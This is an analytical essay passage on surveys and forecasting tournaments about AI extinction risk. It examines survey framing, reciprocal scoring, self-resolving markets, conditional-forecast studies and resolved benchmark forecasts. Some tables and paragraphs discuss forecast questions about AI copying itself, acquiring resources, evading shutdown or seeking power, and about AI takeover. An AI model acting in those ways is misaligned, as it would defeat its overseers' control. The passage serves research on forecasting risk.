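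The 2024 round had a lower response rate, and AI Impacts discarded 23% of the replies because they came from people it shouldn't have invited. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts criticizes a rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed answers. Removing people who never belonged in the sample is more defensible than dropping inconvenient answers, but readers need to know the rule for exclusion in both cases.

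Who was invited probably affects the results more than who declined. In the 2018 conference survey, people at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two mainstream conferences. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Their staff may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This comparison with the public doesn't show how far Anthropic's staff differ from academic researchers.

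Grace says the surveys' forecasts are too rough for anyone to act on the exact numbers, but that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI takes the risk of extinction seriously. The evidence against that idea doesn't depend on the response rate, because about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues gave extinction a probability of 10% or more in the 2024 survey.

### Which versions to publish together

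A report of such a survey has to give separate results for each definition and each framing, because each changes the date by decades. In the 2023 data, the median respondent's 50% date for HLMI is 2043 when the question asks for a year and 2063 when it asks for a probability. For full automation, the median 50% date is 2093 when the question asks for a year. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave full automation a median of only 10% by 2073, so their median 50% date is later than that.

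AI Impacts already publishes both definitions, reports that its answers are sensitive to framing, asks several versions of its extinction question, compares subgroups and releases its anonymised data, which made Adamczewski's reanalysis possible. But it combines the two framings into a single curve for each definition, and until 2024 it combined people's answers only by taking the mean. It should publish the median alongside the mean, since nobody has a convincing argument for preferring either.

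A summary of the survey should also show how much researchers disagree. The main chart in the 2023 paper showed a random selection of individual curves, so readers can see that researchers differ but not by how much. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the answers. In his merged version, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

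## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first results

The AI Impacts surveys collected one set of answers from each of thousands of researchers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 people work on the same questions for four months. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, explains that specialists would bring their knowledge, superforecasters would bring their skill at prediction, and prizes would reward accuracy. This was supposed to lead the two groups to similar forecasts, but their forecasts still differed on most of the risks.

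### The participants and their forecasts

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these two numbers, but her table lists 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 of them answered as AI experts. They weren't a random sample of their professions, because the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. According to the institute, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

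The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team summarised its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. They defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and their definition of AI extinction included any outcome in which AI reduces the population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts.

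| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from their different forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and AI experts gave it 25%. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of them put the chance of extinction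 at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070, meaning that cheap AI can fully replace human labour or has changed the world to a comparable degree. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

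The two superforecaster figures are consistent only if the probability of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. If it were higher, the 1% risk of extinction given AGI by 2070 would by itself push the total risk above 0.225%. A superforecaster who still believes the 1% but now thinks AGI by 2070 is 80% likely should put the total risk of extinction at 0.8% or more.

Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks.

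Asking for percentages may have affected all these forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. One of the institute's staff, replying to comments on its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but if asking for odds lowered answers even tenfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.04%.

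### Four months without agreement

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views and felt freer to do so on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

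The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks only much more capable systems will be dangerous can give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100 without contradicting themselves. Overestimating other people's forecasts is a clearer mistake, because the organisers could compare the guesses with the forecasts those people actually gave.

Some participants gave more mundane reasons in their comments on the announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another thought the arguments were too complicated for comment threads and preferred calls. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many superforecasters with few experts to argue with. Whatever the reason, the final medians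 mostly reflect what people believed when they arrived, so the months of discussion add less to their authority than one might expect.

### How to reward an answer about 2100

For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody will be able to resolve.

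1. The organiser randomly divides the forecasters into groups.
2. Everyone forecasts the same question.
3. The organiser finds each group's median.
4. Each group earns more the closer its median is to that of another group.

Suppose one group thinks a risk is about 2%. If its members expect the other group to study the same evidence carefully and report honestly, their best guess of the other group's median is also about 2%, so they do best by giving their real estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without consulting each other because each expects the others to choose it.

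The tournament used a different version. As Hadshar describes it, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions. An expert could therefore put the risk of extinction at 30%, correctly predict the group medians of 3% and 0.38%, and get an excellent score. The score gave her a reason to learn what others thought, but no direct reason to take care over her own forecast. The published 3% and 0.38% are medians of people's own forecasts, so the incentive behind them was weaker than in the basic form.

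For AI, as for extinction from any cause, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs gave 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

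It could also have a simpler cause. Superforecasters got better scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. People also tend to assume that others share their views. Since more than half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low risks, someone with a low estimate who made that assumption would often have predicted the others correctly, while someone with a high estimate would have predicted them wrongly, even if her own estimate was closer to the truth.

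### What the experiments tested

The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment by Karger and colleagues. They recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them ten forecasting tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, another received rewards under a proper scoring rule, and a third received rewards for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The third group was about as accurate as the second, and both were more accurate than the first. Lehmann (2025) adds in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the third group spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the second.

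He also points out that the experiment didn't test two groups predicting each other. The third group predicted the superforecasters, who had a direct reason to be accurate because the researchers scored them against real outcomes. A participant could therefore reasonably assume that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. In the tournament, nobody could score either group's forecasts for 2100 against an outcome.

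In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies such as lockdowns affected deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this as a setting where researchers validated the method, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the teams' agreement doesn't establish that their estimates were right.

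Narayanan and Kapoor make a better criticism of the method's assumptions. The method works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what the other group will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort helps in forecasting extinction from AI, because there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. The institute has also published the 2022 medians, so future forecasters can base their guesses about the other group on those.

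Suppose a forecaster in a new tournament finds an argument that convinces her the risk is 5%, but she expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. Under a logarithmic score measured against that median, where higher is better, she would get −0.026 for answering 0.4% and −0.063 for answering 5%. She would therefore score better by answering 0.4% and not sharing her argument.

The criticism applies less to the 2022 tournament because its forecasters had no earlier round to copy, although Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 was already public. In a later round, the medians might move closer together because people had learned something or because they had read the same report. Organisers could test whether the old medians influence forecasters by showing them to a randomly chosen half and comparing the two halves' answers.

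### Paying forecasters according to a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a method that does not reward people for copying the current forecast. Ordinary prediction markets pay traders according to what eventually happens, but a self-resolving market uses the last forecast in place of the outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever she knows, and gives a new probability.
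2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5%, it lasts for 20 forecasts on average.
3. When it closes, the organiser treats the final probability as if it were the true one and pays each earlier forecaster for how much she improved on the forecast before hers.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

If r is the final probability, q the forecaster's own and s the one before hers, her payment is

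r × ln(q/s) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))

Suppose a forecaster raises the previous forecast from 10% to 20%. She earns 0.13 if the market closes at 30% and loses 0.04 if it closes at 10%. If she repeats the previous forecast, she earns nothing.

The final forecaster's prediction can be used in place of the true outcome because she has seen all the earlier forecasts and has information of her own. If people report honestly, and each can work out from a forecast what its maker knew, she has everybody's information. The random closing matters because forecasters can't know in advance who will be last.

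Paying people only for agreeing with a later forecaster gives them two reasons to be dishonest. Two people who agree on a confident forecast are paid more than two who agree on an uncertain one. If both say 99%, the score is −0.06, and if both say 50%, it is −0.69. A forecaster might therefore exaggerate to make a later one more confident. If the later forecaster can't see the earlier one's report, the earlier one might instead move it towards what everybody believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that neither strategy raises a forecaster's payment if enough other people, each with separate information, forecast between her and the end. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people come after them.

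The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same prior, and has evidence that is independent of other people's once the true answer is fixed. The tournament gives strong reason to doubt that these assumptions hold for AI risk. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior who know each other's probabilities can't go on disagreeing. The tournament's participants saw each other's arguments for months and still disagreed by a factor of eight. In a market of such people, the final price would depend partly on which kind of person came last, and an honest forecaster who expected a sceptic to come last would lose money by saying 5%.

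Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check. The table shows four of the best-known types.

| Method | What earns a reward | Main difficulty or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Giving the same answer as someone else | A person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because few others will know the species |
| Proxy scoring | Being close to a combination of everyone's answers | One experiment on rare events found it as good as the Brier score, and better than no reward |
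| Peer prediction | Giving a report that helps to predict another person's report | The organiser has to know everyone's prior, and players in one experiment learned to coordinate on false reports |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Giving an answer and also predicting how other people's answers will be distributed | It needs many respondents, and most experiments only told people that honesty would pay |

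In the peer-prediction experiment, people who received a flat fee were more truthful than those paid for matching reports. But telling the truth took no effort in that game, while forecasting the effects of AI takes a lot. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these methods is too weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business.

### The first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results on accuracy in 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by the middle of that year. The resolved questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

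Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| AI result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
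| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results is between 2 and 4 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because all four reflect a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The true Bayes factor is therefore probably closer to the ratio for a single result than to 65, the combined ratio if they were independent. This factor applies to forecasts of how fast AI improves, and both groups could now agree on an early date for AGI and still disagree sixfold about the risk that follows.

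Expecting rapid change made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the 0.60 million the experts had expected and the 0.32 million the superforecasters had expected.

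Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules benefited from the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

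### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who object more broadly to governments acting on such numbers at all, argue that even a much longer record would not help in judging forecasts of extinction. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%. They find that each must answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

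Anyone can recompute these figures.

1. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below 1%. On such a question, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is p × ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.99). Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which they agree, it is 0.000025.
2. Under the Brier score without the factor of 2, her advantage on such a question is (0.01 − p)², which averages 0.00000033 over all questions.
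3. Scores on single questions vary much more than this, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithmic score and about 0.2 for the Brier score.
4. If each answers N questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5/√N for the logarithmic score and √2 × 0.2/√N for the Brier score. F has a 95% chance of leading once her advantage is 1.645 times as large as that.

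Solving for N gives about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a trillion for the Brier score is about right. Their estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is about 20 times too low, because they worked out only how the number of questions scales with the 1% floor and left out the constants.

These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters get different questions, and G's may simply be easier. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then tie exactly on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions cancels out. The same calculation now gives about 108,000 questions for the logarithmic score and 81,000 for the Brier score. A few rare events dominate the result, and allowing for this raises both numbers by roughly a quarter, so about 100,000 is a fair summary for either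 score.

Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%. An organiser who asked only such questions would need roughly 1,000 of them, and about five of the events would happen.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. In the thought experiment, G's 1% is typically only about twice the true probability, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, at least one would happen 95% of the time. This test doesn't require a rival forecaster, and the number of questions it needs is about three divided by the stated probability, or about 100 for events given 3% and 800 for events given 0.38%.

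They also argue that the logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0% gives forecasters a reason to give higher forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards an unsure forecaster for giving the weighted average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 10%, she should say 4.06%. This is her overall probability of the event, not an exaggeration, but a reader who takes it for her most likely estimate will think she is much more worried than she is.

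A track record can therefore expose a forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare risks, but only if it includes hundreds of resolved, unrelated questions about rare events. Thirty-eight mixed questions are far too few. Even a good record of that kind would cover other rare events, such as earthquakes or coups. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that such skill carries over to AI, and this objection is much stronger than their arithmetic.

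### Why accuracy did not predict views about 2100

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so this record of accuracy doesn't favor either the superforecasters' lower forecasts of risk or the worried experts' higher ones.

A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a modest relationship. With 169 people, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15, and with only 30 AI experts, between about −0.36 and 0.36. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

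The mix of questions also makes the result less informative. Someone could earn a good score mainly by expecting little change in hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, without understanding AI. The four AI results in the table are more relevant, but they all reflect the same surprise, so they are a poor test of individual skill.

The correlation could also have been close to zero because participants agreed about the near future. A comment on the announcement quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the people most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who give nearly the same forecasts for 2024 get nearly the same scores, whichever of them is right about 2100. The institute later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would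 change their minds.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, because they gave it 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

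## Short-run questions chosen to test long-run disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, the organisers chose the short-run questions, and forecasters whose predictions for 2100 differed widely gave similar answers to many of them. A more useful method is to start from the long-run forecast and ask about nearer events that would change it.

### Numbers that have to fit together

Let X be the long-run event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and let C be something that may happen by 2030. A forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy

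P(X) = P(C) × P(X|C) + P(not C) × P(X|not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives X a 20% chance and C a 30% chance, and says X would be 35% likely if C happened. Cases with C then contribute 0.3 × 35% = 10.5 points of her 20%. The other 9.5 points must come from the 70% of cases without C, which makes P(X|not C) 9.5/0.7, or about 14%. If she instead puts P(X|not C) at 20%, her answers imply a 24.5% chance of X, and she has to change at least one of them.

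Readers can check this on the day she publishes, and they can catch some errors even if she leaves a number out. If she said that C would raise X to 80%, C alone would contribute 24 points (30% × 80%), more than her overall 20%. Her overall probability also has to lie between her probabilities for X with and without C, so she can't expect to be more worried whatever happens by 2030. And someone who gives X a 0.1% chance can't put more than a 10% chance on seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

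A forecaster who passes this check has committed to changing her forecast if C happens, and other people can see whether she does. If she still says 20% after C, either her conditional forecast was wrong or she should be able to name other news that offset it. Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate, since 20% and 0.1% can both belong to consistent sets of beliefs.

### The odds test

An intermediate prediction separates two views only if they give it clearly different probabilities. Suppose the first view gives event C a 40% chance and the second gives it 30%. If C happens, the Bayes factor is 40/30, or 1.33, for the first view. If it doesn't, the factor is 70/60, or 1.17, for the second. An observer who started at even odds would then give the first view 57% if C happened and 46% if it didn't. Even if 40% were the correct probability every time, it would take about 130 independent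 questions like this, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the first view.

A large ratio often has the same drawback as the tournament's question about Bostrom. If neither side expects C to happen, the odds shift very little when it doesn't.

The answer also has to matter for X. Two people can disagree sharply about whether a government will pass a law while agreeing that the law would have no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Its passage would then show who was better at predicting governments, but not whose estimate of the risk was better.

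### Twenty-two forecasters look for a test

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find questions that meet both conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

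The long-run question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants argued online and in moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

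Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions, and the staff turned the most promising into 33 that each person answered in about ten minutes. The staff developed four of these further and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. For every question, participants gave P(C) and P(X|C), and the researchers calculated P(X|not C) from the rule above. This saved time but removed most of the consistency check, because the calculated number always fits the participant's other answers unless it falls below 0 or above 100%.

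The table gives the median answers to five of the questions and applies the odds test to them, treating each group's median as one person's forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Shift in odds if it happens | Shift in odds if it doesn't | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 towards concerned | 4.5 towards sceptics | 21% / 0.10% |
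| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 towards concerned | 1.3 towards sceptics | 25% / 1% |
| Developers try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 5% | 6 towards concerned | 1.4 towards sceptics | 30% / 0.20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 towards concerned | 1.2 towards sceptics | 25% / 0.10% |
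| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 2 towards sceptics | 1.1 towards concerned | 20% / 0.12% |

The question about mandatory testing separates the groups well whichever way it resolves, but the median member of each said the answer would not change their forecast of catastrophe. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of transformative AI, didn't matter to the median member of either group. Many participants thought 4% growth too ordinary to mean much.

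The question about copying and shutdown refers to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this question would narrow the gap between the two sides most. A typical pair, one from each side, began 22.7 percentage points apart and would be 21.5 points apart on average once the question resolved, a reduction of about 5%.

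The last column of the table shows why the reduction is so small. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. If the sceptics accepted the other side's 25% chance of that finding but kept their own conditional forecasts, their estimate of the risk would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.33%. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what the events of the 2020s would mean, and much less about whether they will happen.

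Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a question that would do much better. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so learning whether it happened would almost eliminate their disagreement about the risk. The project found no real question like this.

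### What each side would learn most from

The researchers also measured each question's value to one person. They calculated how much she should expect the answer to improve her logarithmic score on X, as a share of the improvement she would expect from learning whether X happens. In the example above, with 20%, 30%, 35% and 14%, the share is 5.6%.

The concerned group's best question had a median share of 2.4%. It asked whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. A "yes" would move the median concerned participant's forecast to 6%, and a "no" would move it to 32%. The sceptics' best question had a median share of 1.2%. It asked whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

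Each group would therefore learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would mean important new evidence had appeared. That makes sense for members of the group, but it gives no independent test to an outsider who trusts neither group. The questions also depend on what a few people say about their own beliefs, which makes them easier to influence than questions about deaths or revenue.

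These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the top question was the best of 33, scored by eleven people on each side, and part of its lead is luck. The researchers disclosed that they had searched for the best question, and only a few of the rankings held up in their own uncertainty analysis.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to governments' and the public's response to AI. Final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics, so the groups still didn't overlap.

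Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's list of its best arguments, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

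The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The answer to a question that resolves in 2030 gives little evidence about how quickly power would shift after AI had overtaken people at most mental work.

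Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to more general habits of thought. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group often began their reasoning with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

Readers disagreed about what the failure to converge shows. One thought the arguments for high risk can't be very good if they don't persuade careful forecasters. Another replied that the institute had picked these forecasters for their scepticism, so their resistance is much weaker evidence than a random sample's would be. One of the sceptics answered that it is still some evidence, because many hours of debate could have exposed flaws in their early thinking and raised their forecasts a little.

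Another reader objected that the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected. In the rest, the economy would grow and some people would survive, but without any control over their future. The institute had also collected forecasts for a broader outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%, still far apart but much closer in relative terms than the 20% and 0.12% under the original definition.

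Opponents often fail to converge outside AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The institute had also tried to get better questions from interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would most change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. An event counted as plausible if the person gave it at least a 10% chance, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. The linked events form a branching diagram, or conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight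 superforecasters judge how informative the questions were.

The researchers then compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

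The most informative question, with an average share of 6.3%, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively. The second, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or stop 5% of adults from voting. The most informative platform question had a share of only 0.28%.

The platform questions were easy to beat, because people there choose questions that interest them and nobody selects for relevance to extinction. There were also only eight judges, and they were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the ranking might differ with other judges. But the interviews shifted attention towards neglected subjects. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the platform set.

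Anyone can now forecast the best questions on Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the question about 2100 with the four most informative earlier ones and asks for forecasts of the 2100 question given each of them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests also using such questions to put one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's view. This can show a reader which number she disagrees with, as the 0.33% calculation did for the sceptics.

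### A set of forecasts that has resolved

The collaboration's questions mostly resolve in 2030, but at the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The forecasters were mostly readers of the site, and half expected high-level machine intelligence, as defined in the AI Impacts surveys, by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

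| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
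| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster was very close on two of the five benchmarks and missed Cybench by 20 points. The organisers added some of the starting values weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so some forecasters worked from lower figures. Earlier forecasters did worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, and within a year AI systems had far exceeded the forecast for competition mathematics.

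Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, whereas the December total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8-fold. This error matters more than one on a benchmark because the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had rated deep learning revenue as one of the more informative things to know about extinction risk.

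Forecasters also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score, without the factor of 2, is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave more ambitious benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As with the tournament's 38 resolved questions, these results don't favour either long-run view. The comparison was also narrow, because 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040. Someone may also expect them late because she thinks high benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work, in which case a year of rising scores fits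 her view as well as the view that the machines will arrive soon.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

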